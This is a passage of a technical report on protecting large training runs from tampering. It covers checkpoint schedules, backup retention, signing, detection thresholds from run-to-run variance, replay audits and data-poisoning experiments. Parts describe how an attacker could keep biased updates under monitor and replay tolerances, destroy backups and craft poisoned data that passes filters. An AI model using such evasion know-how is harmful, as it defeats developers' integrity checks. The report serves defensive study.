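With a single check at the end of each period, the timing of a strike within the period makes no difference, but the number of strikes does. An attacker who corrupts the run once every 8.2 hours, or 41 times in two weeks, makes every period fail, so the run never advances. The formula applies only if the owner can limit the number of strikes. If an intruder can strike at most five times in a 54-day run before the owner finds the way in, $\lambda$ becomes five divided by the length of the run, and the best period is 7.2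 hours. In the worst case the owner loses 72 hours, again half to checking and saving and half to repeated work.

A predictable schedule also lets an attacker act when nobody is looking. The situation resembles the game in *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013), in which two players fight over one resource, each can seize it at any time for a fee, and neither sees the other's moves as they happen. If the defender moves every eight hours, an attacker who learns this can strike just after each move and hold the resource almost all the time. *FlipThem*, which studies a version of the game with several resources, finds that fixed schedules work well against attackers who don't adapt and poorly against those who do. Random timing keeps the attacker from knowing when the next check will come, but the attacker can still work out a best response to it. *QFlip* (2019) cites the result that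 a greedy adaptive strategy is optimal against exponentially distributed intervals as well as fixed ones.

*Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a system that verifies randomly chosen transitions from one training state to the next. Checking each transition with a probability of 1% didn't meaningfully slow training. At that rate, an attacker who tampered with 300 steps would have about a 5% chance of escaping detection, assuming a check catches any tampering in the step it examines. In tests on a model with 100 million weights, changes too small to catch left the model's top-ranked outputs the same and barely changed the scores that determine the ranking. But those tests altered only a single transition, and a small bias in the same direction at every step could still add up.

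### How long to keep the copies

Frequent saving doesn't help if every saved copy contains the damage. Once tampering has passed a check, every later checkpoint contains it, and the owner can recover only from a copy made before the tampering began. At least one copy must therefore be older than the detection latency. An owner who keeps the latest $k$ checkpoints, saved at intervals $T$, is sure to have a clean one if the latency never exceeds $(k-1)T$.

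Saving checkpoints faster can therefore make an owner more likely to lose every clean copy, if the owner also saves more often and keeps the same number of copies. In *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013) consider a supercomputer that keeps three checkpoints. On average, it has a silent error every 8.8 hours and takes about 18 minutes to discover one. If saving takes ten minutes, the interval that wastes the least time is about 100 minutes, and the chance of losing every clean copy during ten days of work is one in 2,617. If better equipment cuts the saving time to one minute, the least wasteful interval falls below 35 minutes. The three copies then span a much shorter period, and the chance rises to one in two. Reducing it to one in 10,000 requires spacing the copies 111 minutes apart, which raises the wasted time from under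 10% to 15%.

Stealthy tampering may take far longer than 18 minutes to discover. If discovery takes fourteen days and the run saves a checkpoint every 8.2 hours, the owner needs to keep 42 copies to still have one from before the tampering. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts the full state of a typical run at 14 bytes per weight, so one copy for a model with 405 billion weights takes up 5.7 terabytes, and 42 copies take up 238 terabytes. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storing them would cost about $4,800 a month.

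On 10,000 GPUs at an assumed $2 an hour each, each lost hour of training costs $20,000. Repeating a single 8.2-hour period costs about $164,000, and repeating fourteen days costs $6.72 million. If the owner discovers the tampering on day 50 and has no clean backup, repeating all 50 days costs $24 million.

The owner can save space by thinning out the older copies. In their 2013 paper, Aupy and colleagues suggest keeping some older checkpoints instead of an unbroken run of recent ones. Copies about one, two, four, eight and sixteen days old would cover a latency of fourteen days with five files instead of 42. The drawback is a longer rollback. If tampering began nine days ago, the owner has to return to the sixteen-day-old copy and repeat a week of untampered training.

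A rollback also loses more when the owner discovers the damage late, whereas the decision model assumes the same loss for every rollback. If the owner discovers a wrecked model within one period and a slightly weakened one after fourteen days, the second rollback loses 41 times as much as the first. If $R = 0.5$ for the wrecked model, $R$ is about 20 points for the weakened one. An owner who found a 1.7-point drop that late would do better to keep the weaker model, even with a clean copy in storage. Backups therefore offer little protection against small damage unless the owner discovers it quickly.

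The owner must still work out which copies are clean. In the 2017 chapter, Aupy and colleagues call this the most serious drawback of keeping many checkpoints, since an owner who doesn't know when the error struck can't tell which copies came before it. With a reliable test, the owner can find the last clean copy by testing the middle one, discarding the half that can't contain it, and repeating. Six tests are enough for 42 copies. Slow tampering makes such a test hard to find, because a copy saved one day after the tampering began may differ from a clean one by less than the ordinary variation. Records of when an intruder gained access may then be better evidence than the model's accuracy.

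*Partial Detectors Versus Replication To Cope With Silent Errors* (Benoit, Herault and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to recover from accidental errors. It assumes that an error grows as the computation continues and that a detector will catch it within $D$ steps. The owner keeps two checkpoints, $D-1$ steps apart, and runs the detector after another $D-1$ steps. If the detector finds nothing, the newer checkpoint must be clean, because any error in it would have grown large enough to detect. The owner can then replace the older one. If the detector finds an error, the owner returns to the older checkpoint, which an earlier check cleared.

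The scheme depends on $D$, the upper limit on detection latency. Benoit and colleagues point out that without such a limit, an error may stay hidden until the computation ends, and nobody can be sure that the result is correct. An accidental error might well grow until a detector finds it, but a careful attacker keeps the tampering small to avoid detection, so no retention period can guarantee recovery.

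### Fast checkpoints and where they are stored

Several recent systems can save a run at every step because each save barely interrupts training. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, which copies the training state while the processors work on other parts of the step. On 16,384 GPUs, a conventional save stopped training for 13 seconds, and a ByteRobust save stopped it for 0.02 seconds. With a crash every 2.8 hours, as in Meta's Llama 3 run, Young's formula would give a best interval between saves of eight and a half minutes for the conventional method and 20 seconds for ByteRobust. Operators who save to remote storage tend to do so every 30 minutes or every 100 steps.

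Bhardwaj and colleagues' system, Checkmate, avoids copying from the GPUs. The training machines already exchange gradients, so network switches can send duplicate gradients to a separate group of ordinary processors, which apply the same updates to their own copy of the model. *PHOENIX* (2026) saved to memory at every step and found no observable slowdown. Han and colleagues' system, TierCheck, makes frequent small records of changes and occasional full copies. *LayerCheck* (2026) saves less of the layers that change slowly, but saving at every step still added 11.7% to 20.0% to training time, nearly all of it spent reading and writing checkpoints.

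| System | Interval | Measured cost | Scale of the test | Where the copies are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteRobust (Wan and colleagues) | Every step | Under 0.9% | Up to 16,384 GPUs | Memory and disks of the training machines |
| Checkmate (Bhardwaj and colleagues) | Every step | Almost none | 12 training machines | Separate group of processors |
| *PHOENIX* | Every step | None observed | Up to 64 machines | Memory |
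| TierCheck (Han and colleagues) | Frequent partial copies, occasional full ones | Under 10 seconds per checkpoint | 16 GPUs, models of up to 40 billion weights | Local memory, a neighbour's memory, remote storage |
| *LayerCheck* | Every step | 11.7–20.0% | Three models, one with 7 billion weights | Storage |

Engineers designed ByteRobust and TierCheck to recover from crashes. The newest copy is best for that, but it is the least useful against stealthy tampering because it is the most likely to contain the changes. ByteRobust alternates between two buffers in memory, so they hold only the last step or two. TierCheck deletes its copies in memory once a full copy has safely reached remote storage. A run can therefore save thousands of times a day and still have no clean copy from last week, unless the owner sets up a separate archive.

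Checkmate's duplicate copy could also help detect tampering. Its processors apply each update themselves, so if somebody altered the weights or the optimizer on the GPUs, the two copies would no longer match. But an attacker who corrupted the gradients before the machines exchanged them would corrupt both copies equally, so comparing them would not reveal the attack.

### Attacks on the recovery itself

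An attacker who can strike more than once may do more damage with destructive attacks than with a stealthy one. In the decision model, three destructive attacks cause the owner a loss of 1.5 points, slightly more than the best single stealthy attack. The owner might at first mistake them for accidents, which are common. Over three months, ByteDance's platform recorded 38,236 failures with clear error messages and 5,948 without. When a run's numbers turned into invalid values, engineers took 71 minutes on average to locate the fault and restart, compared with less than two minutes for the other faults that Wan and colleagues list. On 10,000 GPUs at the same assumed price, 71 minutes costs about $24,000.

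Each time training visibly fails, the owner has another chance to find the cause. The ByteRobust system responds to failures by removing suspect machines and restarting the run. If the failures continue, it reverts recent code changes, which would also remove any malicious code that arrived with them. A three-month job on 9,600 GPUs that used this system spent up to 97% of its time on productive training. However, the failures it handled were mostly accidents, and an insider could adapt to each repair.

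Destroying the backups first would make the attack more effective. The owner's case then moves from the first row of the four-case table to the second, where wrecking the model loses the owner 60 points instead of 0.5. Copies in the memory and on the disks of the training machines are vulnerable because an intruder who controls those machines controls the copies too. Remote storage is safer only if the account that runs the training can't delete from it. The usual remedy is write-once storage, on which nobody can change or erase a file before a set date, or a copy on a medium with no network connection. An offline copy takes longer to make and restore, but the archive needs only a few copies a week.

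A subtler attacker alters a checkpoint instead of deleting it, so that the owner restores a damaged model, believing it is clean. Digital signatures protect against this because a saved checkpoint, unlike the weights of a running model, should never change. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, describes the method. A program computes a hash, a short fingerprint, for each file, or for each portion of a very large one. It lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with a secret key. Before loading the checkpoint, the owner recomputes the hashes and compares them with the signed list. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced an open-source library that does this for models of any format and size.

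As with software packages, a signature doesn't prove that the file was good when it was signed, and CoSAI states that signing can't guarantee a model's performance. Timing therefore matters. CoSAI advises developers to sign as early as possible and to verify just before loading, because an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and its publication. Checkpoints should therefore be signed when they are saved. The key should be on a different machine from the training program, or an intruder on the training machine could sign altered checkpoints. A signature doesn't stop anybody from deleting the file, so the owner still needs write-once storage.

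The owner can also commit to a whole series of checkpoints. *SciCheck* (2026) combines the hashes of all the checkpoints from one pass through the data into a single hash, called a Merkle root, and records it in a ledger. If someone later swaps one of those checkpoints, the root will no longer match the ledger. A matching record still doesn't prove that the training was honest. *SciCheck* cites work on proof-of-learning, in which a trainer logs checkpoints and a verifier repeats some of the steps between them. Attackers forged logs that passed this check with less work than honest training takes. *SciCheck* also keeps only the parts of the run it will later verify, so its record helps an auditor but can't replace an archive.

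To keep damage out of the archive, the owner has to test each checkpoint before saving it. In the models of Aupy and colleagues, a perfect test removes the risk of losing every clean copy, because every saved checkpoint is clean. The alarms that operators already run for reliability are too coarse for this. ByteRobust treats a fivefold rise in the loss or the gradient's length as a sign of a fault, which would catch many wrecked models but not a fall of two percentage points in accuracy. Measuring accuracy on held-back examples is a better test. Like any monitor, it can still miss an attack, and in the decision model the best stealthy attack passes three times out of four. The owner should therefore treat a copy that has passed as only probably clean, and keep older copies as well.

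A patient attacker can also stay hidden until every clean checkpoint has been deleted. If the owner deletes checkpoints after fourteen days, tampering that goes unnoticed for fifteen will affect every copy that remains, and some poisoning attacks build up for a long time before they do visible harm. Keeping a few checkpoints for the whole run, perhaps one a week, limits this risk, and they cost little to store. They can't help if the tampering was there from the first step. In that case the fault is usually in the data or the software, which a rollback doesn't change. Unless the owner finds and removes it, the resumed run will load the same poisoned examples or malicious library and suffer the same damage.

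## How small a loss of accuracy a developer can notice

The decision model assumed that an owner notices a two-point loss of accuracy half the time. A real owner's threshold depends on how much accuracy varies between honest runs of the same set-up, and on whether the owner has an honest run to compare with the suspect one.

### How much honest runs differ

Two honest runs produce different models because each starts from random weights and reads the data in a random order. Rounding adds to the difference. A processor rounds after every addition, so the same numbers added in a different order give a slightly different sum. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) lists this among the causes of variation, and its runs of a Go-playing program varied considerably even with the same random seed. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), changing a single bit in the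 starting weights made networks disagree by the end of training as much as networks trained from different seeds.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) reports the largest set of repeats, with a small image classifier trained 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 at each of several training lengths. After 64 passes through the data, the networks averaged 94.42% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. After four passes, the standard deviation was 0.56 points.

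Most of the 0.15-point standard deviation came from the test set rather than from differences between the networks. Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves, and the quarter of the networks that scored best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Each network gets some borderline images right by luck. Jordan estimates that the standard deviation would be 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of similar images, and a thousand networks trained on ImageNet gave nearly the same figure. An owner can therefore reduce the noise by testing on more images, without training anything. On Jordan's figures, ten times as many images would cut the standard deviation from 0.15 to about 0.06 points.

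Accuracy can vary much more between runs of fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a new task. Jordan fine-tuned the language model BERT-Large a thousand times and found a standard deviation of 2.24 points, nearly all of it from real differences in quality between the resulting models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) also found that fine-tuning runs varied about twice as much as the choice of 1,000 test questions would explain.

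*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared language models trained from scratch at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten runs per size using different random seeds. Accuracy was consistent across seeds in all but two of the fifty runs. But models of the same size agreed only moderately on individual questions, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. An owner therefore can't treat changed answers as evidence of tampering when the total score is normal.

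Measurements on larger models are scarcer. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three runs of a 3-billion-weight model, a standard deviation of about 0.25 points. The same three runs differed by up to 1.6 points on a single grammar benchmark.

The loss varies less. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.0036 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) for small language models. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues, 2026) found 0.0027 nats over five seeds at about 50 million weights, and less in larger models. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026), the final loss at 8 billion and 30 billion weights varied by only 0.03% to 0.06% across three repeated runs on a trillion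 tokens (word fragments).

An owner who measures this spread needs to check that the seed changes everything it should. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed set the starting weights but was never passed to the code that shuffles the data, so the repeated runs all read the data in the same order. The resulting spread is a lower bound, so a threshold based on it would be too strict. The error may be small, since *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found a standard deviation of 0.0076 nats when only the starting weights changed and 0.0082 when the data order changed too, though each figure comes from only five runs.

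### From a spread to a threshold

Suppose the owner has one suspect run and one honest reference run, and honest runs have a standard deviation of $s$. The difference between two honest runs then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$. To limit false alarms to 5%, the owner raises an alarm only when the suspect run scores at least $1.645\sqrt{2}\,s$ below the reference. To catch tampering 80% of the time, the true drop must exceed that line by a further $0.842\sqrt{2}\,s$. The smallest drop that the owner can reliably notice is therefore

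$$d = (1.645 + 0.842)\,\sqrt{2}\;s \approx 3.5\,s$$

If $s$ is 0.3 points, $d$ is about 1.06 points. If the owner has $m$ reference runs and compares the suspect run with their average, the formula becomes $d = 2.49\,s\sqrt{1 + 1/m}$. This formula assumes that the owner knows $s$. An owner who has to estimate $s$ from the same few reference runs needs a wider margin, which the last column of the table gives for a true $s$ of 0.3.

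| Reference runs | Smallest noticeable drop, $s$ known | Smallest noticeable drop, $s$ estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 points | No estimate possible |
| 2 | 0.91 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Unlimited | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Extra reference runs are therefore useful mainly for estimating the ordinary spread. Once the owner knows the spread, going from one reference run to ten lowers the threshold by only about a quarter, because the suspect run still has its own random error. A larger test set can lower it further. For Jordan's classifier, ten times as many test images would lower the threshold from 0.5 points to 0.2 with a single reference run. The drops of about two points that Rahaman and colleagues caused on CIFAR-100 are well above both thresholds.

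Small tests of reasoning are much noisier. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine finished models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to sample answers. Scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, and varied most on two mathematics contests of 30 and 40 questions. With a standard deviation of 5 points, an owner who ran each model once could miss a 17-point drop. Averaging 20 evaluations would reduce that standard deviation to about 1.1 points.

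Checking many benchmarks raises the chance of a false alarm. If an owner applies a test with a 5% false-positive rate to each of 20 independent benchmarks, an untampered run has a 64% chance of failing at least one. To limit false alarms, the owner has to choose the deciding measure in advance or require a larger drop on each benchmark.

### Forecasts in place of a second run

*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) trained a 7-billion-weight model ten times, changing only the starting weights. That is impractical for the largest models. Meta's model card for the 405-billion-weight Llama reports 30.84 million GPU-hours of training, of which the 54 days mentioned earlier were only a part. Repeating it would cost about $62 million at the $2 an hour assumed earlier. Developers instead train a series of small models and extrapolate. A common formula for the loss of a model with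 $N$ weights trained on $D$ tokens is

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where the small runs determine the constants $A$, $B$, $E$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A second fitted curve converts the loss into benchmark accuracy.

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested such forecasts at the Allen Institute for AI. They used small models, the largest with 3.2 billion weights, to predict the scores of OLMo 2 13B, an open model with 13 billion weights. They had only one run of the large model, so they estimated its noise from how much its scores varied over the last 30 checkpoints. To check this shortcut, they trained 20 models with a billion weights each, half with different starting weights and half with different data orders. Benchmarks that varied a lot between checkpoints also varied a lot between runs, so the shortcut is good for ranking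 benchmarks by noise, though the amount of variation between checkpoints may differ from the amount between runs.

The table converts their relative noise figures into points and sets them beside the forecast errors.

| Benchmark | Spread between checkpoints | Noticeable drop with one reference run | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 0.3 points | 0.9 points | 0.3 points |
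| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.9 | 3.2 | 8.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.3 | 4.7 | 7.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 1.9 | 6.9 | 7.7 |

Each error comes from a single forecast, so the small error on HellaSwag may be luck. If an error of 1.7 points is typical for MMLU, the owner can reliably notice only a drop of at least about 2.5 times that, or 4.2 points, whereas a twin run would reveal a drop of 1.1 points. On ARC Challenge, an attacker could lower accuracy by about 20 points before the owner could reliably detect it from the forecast. Averaging 30 benchmarks reduced the error to 1.03 points, but a drop would still have to be at least about 2.6 points for the owner to notice it reliably.

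Heineman and colleagues also tried replacing accuracy with bits per byte, which measures how improbable the correct answer is under the model. Bits per byte changes with every small shift in that probability, while accuracy changes only when an answer flips between right and wrong. The switch cut the relative error in forecasting the 30-benchmark average from 2.3% to 0.4%. An owner looking for small losses should therefore forecast bits per byte as well as accuracy.

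Developers who rely on a forecast also assume that nobody tampered with the small runs. If a malicious library has weakened every model the company trains, the small models will lie on a slightly worse curve, and the large one may match the forecast exactly.

Ordinary engineering changes can also make a forecast unreliable. Agrusa and colleagues trained models with 4-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise than the usual 16-bit arithmetic. Their best method ended with a loss about 1.2% higher than 16-bit training for a model with 8 billion weights, and 0.8% higher for one with 30 billion. Both gaps are more than ten times the variation between repeated runs, even though nobody had tampered with the training. An owner who had just changed the number format could easily blame it for a higher loss that tampering had caused. A short trial wouldn't identify the cause, because the ranking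 of the methods kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens.

### Ordinary loss spikes

In a loss spike, the loss jumps suddenly during training and may not come back down. The two unusual runs in *PolyPythias*, both of models with 410 million weights, had spikes and then lost accuracy, though nobody had tampered with them. If one run in 25 spikes without tampering, one in 1,000 is tampered with, and tampering always causes a spike, then only about one spike in 41 is due to an attacker. At those rates, engineers who treat spikes as accidents will nearly always be right, which makes it easier for an attacker who causes one to go undetected.

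Bad data can also make training diverge, but not in every run. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) added noise to training text and counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 nats above its lowest point for 600 steps. Of four noisy runs that differed only in their random seed, two diverged and a third spiked but recovered. On clean text, none of 20 seeds diverged at any model size studied. An owner who restarts a failed run with a new seed may therefore see it succeed and attribute the failure to bad luck, even though the harmful data remain.

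Statistics of the weights may give an earlier warning. Van der Wal and colleagues tracked measures such as the average size and variance of the weights, and the two bad runs departed from the usual pattern long before their scores fell. But the method needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final accuracy reliably. It is also based on only ten runs of that size, two of which failed, so it may only separate failed runs from normal ones. A run that ends one point below normal without a spike would be much harder to detect.

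### Checking by recomputation

Another approach avoids the question of what accuracy to expect. The owner divides the run into short segments, saves the training state at each boundary, and later recomputes a random sample of segments from their saved starting points. If a recomputed segment doesn't end where the original did, something interfered with one of them. When the owner replays a fraction $q$ of the segments and an attacker has tampered with $k$ of them, the chance of replaying at least one tampered segment is

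$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

At $q = 5\%$, replay has a 92% chance of catching the tampering if fifty segments were altered, but only a 5% chance if one was. Replay therefore works best against prolonged, subtle tampering, while a loss alarm works best against a single drastic change.

Spreading tampering over more steps makes it harder for the statistical monitor to detect but more likely to be caught by a replay. In the earlier calculation for a 10,000-step run, an attacker could hide a total push of $20\sigma$ from the monitor by spreading it evenly over every step. Suppose the owner splits that run into 1,000 segments of ten steps and replays 5% of them. To keep the chance of a replay hitting tampered work below 10%, the attacker can tamper with only two segments. Over those twenty steps, the attacker can hide a total push of only about $0.9\sigma$ from the monitor.

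This holds only if a replay reveals the tampering it covers. An honest replay may not match exactly, as *OVIG* (2026) explains, because devices use different software routines and add numbers in different orders. Short segments limit how much these differences grow, but the owner still has to allow some discrepancy. *SciCheck* measures how far the replay ends from the recorded weights, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. If the owner tolerates 1%, an attacker can push the weights by just under 1% in the same direction in every segment. After 1,000 segments, this adds up to nearly ten segments' worth of movement. The owner can make this harder by replaying on identical hardware with a fixed order of arithmetic, which allows a much tighter tolerance, or by checking whether the discrepancies from many segments point the same way.

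The owner can limit the cost of checking a run by replaying only part of it. For a run the size of Llama 3 405B, replaying 5% would take about 1.5 million GPU-hours and cost $3 million, compared with $62 million for a second run. Replaying 1%, the rate discussed earlier, would cost about $617,000 and still catch most prolonged tampering. But the owner also has to store a full training state for every segment that might be replayed. For 1,000 segments, that is about 5.7 petabytes, or $114,000 a month at the storage price assumed earlier.

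The owner could save space by choosing the segments to check in advance and storing only those. An intruder who saw which states the program saved would then know which segments to avoid tampering with. *SciCheck* prevents this by choosing the segments with a random number generated only after the trainer has committed to the record.

Replay also misses a fault that is present in both runs. A second machine that loads the same malicious library will reproduce the tampered result, so the two results will match. The replay machine therefore needs software from an independent source, and preferably different administrators. Poisoned data can also pass, because a faithful replay of a poisoned batch gives the same update. *SciCheck* guards against substituted data by replaying on the agreed dataset, but this doesn't help if the agreed dataset was bad from the start.

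### Proof-of-learning and its successors

Much of the research on replay addresses a different problem, that of trainers who claim to have done work they never did. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, the scheme of logged checkpoints and repeated steps mentioned earlier. According to *ReplayAudit* (2026), the original method prioritizes the largest updates. This is sensible for finding fabricated steps but works poorly for subtle tampering, which makes small changes. If steps are sampled at random instead, any kind of step may be checked, including those with small updates.

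*ReplayAudit* combines the two ideas for customers who pay an outside firm to fine-tune a model. The firm seals a record of measurements from every training step. An auditor then sorts the steps into groups by those measurements and replays steps chosen at random from the groups. In *OVIG*, a committee re-runs stretches of training from saved states on its own machines.

*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) studies reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, using a tamper-evident log of every step. Even an exact match when replaying the log confirms only that nobody altered it afterwards and that the simulated environment responds the same way again. It doesn't confirm that the claimed training procedure produced the log, because this kind of replay leaves out the optimizer and the random-number state.

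Other designs try to show which program ran. In *Training Witnesses*, the verifier first checks a signed statement that the training machine started from a known build of the software, then checks that the final model belongs to the recorded run, and finally examines the sampled updates. The signed statement would expose an unapproved library but not a flaw in an approved one. *ReplayAudit* describes AFTUNE, a 2026 system that does part of the checking inside an enclave, a protected area of a processor, so the owner has to trust the enclave.

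A zero-knowledge proof lets the trainer show mathematically that each training step followed a stated rule, without revealing the data or the weights and without the verifier having to repeat the step. The proof covers only what the rule includes. If the rule describes the optimizer's arithmetic but not the choice of data, an attacker can reorder the batches and every proof will still be valid.

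## Experiments with attackers who supply data or updates

A replay can't expose data that were bad from the start, so an attacker who supplies data mainly has to get past filters on the data and tests of the finished model. Researchers have measured how much such an attacker can lower a model's accuracy, and how much a dishonest participant in distributed training can lower it by sending false updates. The results vary widely, mostly because the experiments give the attacker control of very different shares of the data or of the participants.

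### Trading damage against suspicion

A regression model predicts a number, such as the interest rate on a loan, rather than a category. Companies use such models to monitor aircraft engines and plan maintenance, often with sensor data. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) argue that an attacker may well control a large share of these data. Because only a few suppliers make the sensors, an attacker who finds one vulnerability can compromise many devices with almost no extra effort. The attacker can then alter many measurements slightly instead of a few drastically.

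A simple case shows why that helps. Suppose honest measurements scatter around a straight line with standard deviation $\sigma$. The attacker adds points $k\sigma$ above the line, spread along its length like the honest ones. If the added points make up a fraction $f$ of the data, an ordinary fit moves the line up by $fk\sigma$. If 3% of the points are poisoned, they must lie $10\sigma$ above the line to raise it by $0.3\sigma$, and any filter would detect them. With 30% poisoned, they need to be only $1\sigma$ above the line, and nearly a third of the honest points lie at least that far from it. The damage is modest, though, since the mean squared error (the average of the model's squared mistakes) rises by $0.3^2$, or 9%.

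Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' attacker looks for poisoned points that serve two objectives at once. The first is damage, which they measure as the model's mean squared error on clean data. The second is a low risk of detection. A weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 combines them:

$$\text{attacker's score} = \alpha \times \text{damage} - (1-\alpha) \times \text{risk}$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the attacker cares only about damage. At 0.3 the attack is stealthy but still does some harm, and at 0.1 stealth dominates. The weight $\alpha$ is meaningful only if damage and stealth are on a similar scale. In a synthetic example without rescaling, the poisoned points jumped from far outside the honest data to well inside it when $\alpha$ fell from 1 to 0.6. With rescaling, they moved inwards gradually as $\alpha$ fell.

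The measure of risk compares each poisoned point with two lines, one a standard deviation $\sigma$ above the line that fits the clean data and one $\sigma$ below, and multiplies the two squared errors. For a single point at a distance $r$ from the clean line, the product is proportional to $(r^2-\sigma^2)^2$, which is zero at $r=\sigma$ and grows quickly beyond that. The least suspicious point by this measure therefore still shifts the model, which a point on the clean line would not do.

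The experiments used four real datasets, on loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of household appliances, with between 253 and 9,868 training examples each. The poisoned share ranged from zero to 45%, and each result is an average over ten random splits of the data. The attacker knew the data and the type of model but not which defence the owner would use. When the owner used no defence, the error rose with $\alpha$, so stealthier attacks did less damage. Small neural networks had larger errors than linear models.

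Carnerero-Cano and colleagues then tried three established defences. TRIM fits the model repeatedly, each time keeping the points with the smallest errors. Huber regression gives large errors less weight, and SEVER removes points whose gradients look unusual. For each defence, they report how much it reduced the test error compared with using no defence, so a negative figure means the defence increased the error.

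Many of the figures were negative. Some defences helped against attackers who ignored detection only while the poisoned share was low, for example below 15%, and did harm above that. Most defences left the linear models with a larger error than no defence when facing the stealthiest attack. Huber regression did poorly on every dataset except the appliances one. The defences generally did even worse on neural networks.

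The straight-line example shows how a filter can increase the damage from poisoning. With 30% of the points $1\sigma$ too high, the fitted line lies $0.3\sigma$ too high. The poisoned points are then $0.7\sigma$ from the line, while the honest points have a typical error of $1.04\sigma$. A filter that discards the 40% of points with the largest errors therefore keeps 84% of the poisoned points but only half of the honest ones, and the honest ones it keeps are more often above the true line than below it. The next fit lies $0.57\sigma$ too high. Repeating the filtering and fitting until nothing changes leaves the line about $0.84\sigma$ too high and the mean squared error 71% above normal, compared with 9% without the filter.

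Some of the harm in the experiments may come from how aggressively the filters were set. Several of these defences require the user to specify in advance how many points to discard, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues chose 40% because they were testing such large attacks. An owner who expected fewer bad points would discard fewer, which would do less harm to a model with mostly clean data but would let more poison through in a heavy attack. In another synthetic example, even when the researchers gave TRIM the exact number of poisoned points, it failed to remove them all once the share passed about 24%.

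Their own defence, BayesClean, doesn't need that number. It uses a form of regression that predicts a range as well as a value. Poisoned points that conflict with the clean ones make the data look noisier, which widens the range, and BayesClean rejects points that are too far from the predicted value relative to that range. It did about as well as the other defences against aggressive attacks with few poisoned points. When more than roughly 20% to 30% of the points were poisoned, it beat most of them, including against stealthy attacks, and on some datasets it recovered a larger part of the lost accuracy as that share grew. DUTI, a defence that relies on a small set of trusted examples, also did well except on the house prices, where it had only eight trusted examples.

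BayesClean also rejects many honest points. In the experiments it rejected points more than half a standard deviation from the prediction, which would keep only 38% of honest points if the noise is normal and the limit applies equally on both sides. More importantly, the attackers didn't know about BayesClean. An attacker who did could aim for its narrower band, just as the existing attack aims for points one standard deviation out, and nobody has shown how much of BayesClean's advantage would remain.

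The attack in this work is stealthy only in that it hides individual points from a filter. The finished model still makes larger errors, which an owner with clean test data could measure. In the industrial cases that motivate the attack, the owner may not have such data. If the test data come from the same compromised sensors, the model's predictions will match them. The owner could also attribute a growing error to gradual change in the machines. The experiments removed that complication by splitting the data at random instead of by date.

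### Poisoned points that pass the filters

Attackers who prepared for the owner's filters were already far more successful in older experiments on classification. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, added 3% poisoned examples to two text datasets and trained linear classifiers on them. The error rate rose from 3% to 24% for detecting spam emails and from 12% to 29% for telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones.

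These losses occurred despite five filters, each of which discarded the most unusual 5% of every class. Two measured how far an example lay from the average of its class, one in all directions and the other only in the direction that separates the two classes. A third measured how badly a model trained on all the data fitted the example. The fourth removed examples far from their nearest neighbours, and the fifth removed those outside the main patterns of the dataset. None of the earlier attacks that Koh and colleagues tested got past these filters, because the attacks' designers hadn't considered any defence.

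In the new attacks, the attacker coordinated the poisoned examples. The attacker placed them close together, because an example with several close neighbours doesn't look isolated, even if the whole group is far from everything else. Against filters that a small group can't fool, the attacker chose only positions that the filter would accept. In one version, the attacker first picked a damaged model that would do badly on the test but still fit the training data well, then looked for poisoned examples that would lead training to produce it. Those examples fit the damaged model well, so an owner who looks for badly fitted examples after training will miss them.

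Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularization, a common precaution, can make a model more vulnerable to poisoning. Regularization penalises large weights, which limits how much any one example can change the model. But it also makes the model less able to fit a small group of poisoned examples without disturbing everything else.

The attackers knew the clean training data, the training procedure and the test set. Koh and colleagues assumed this so that a defence would also hold against the best-informed opponent. The filters were automatic, and a human reader might still have found the poisoned texts strange. Spam accuracy fell from 97% to 76%, so one test on clean emails would have shown that something was wrong. The owner would then have struggled to find the cause, since every filter had passed the data.

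### Small changes to many images

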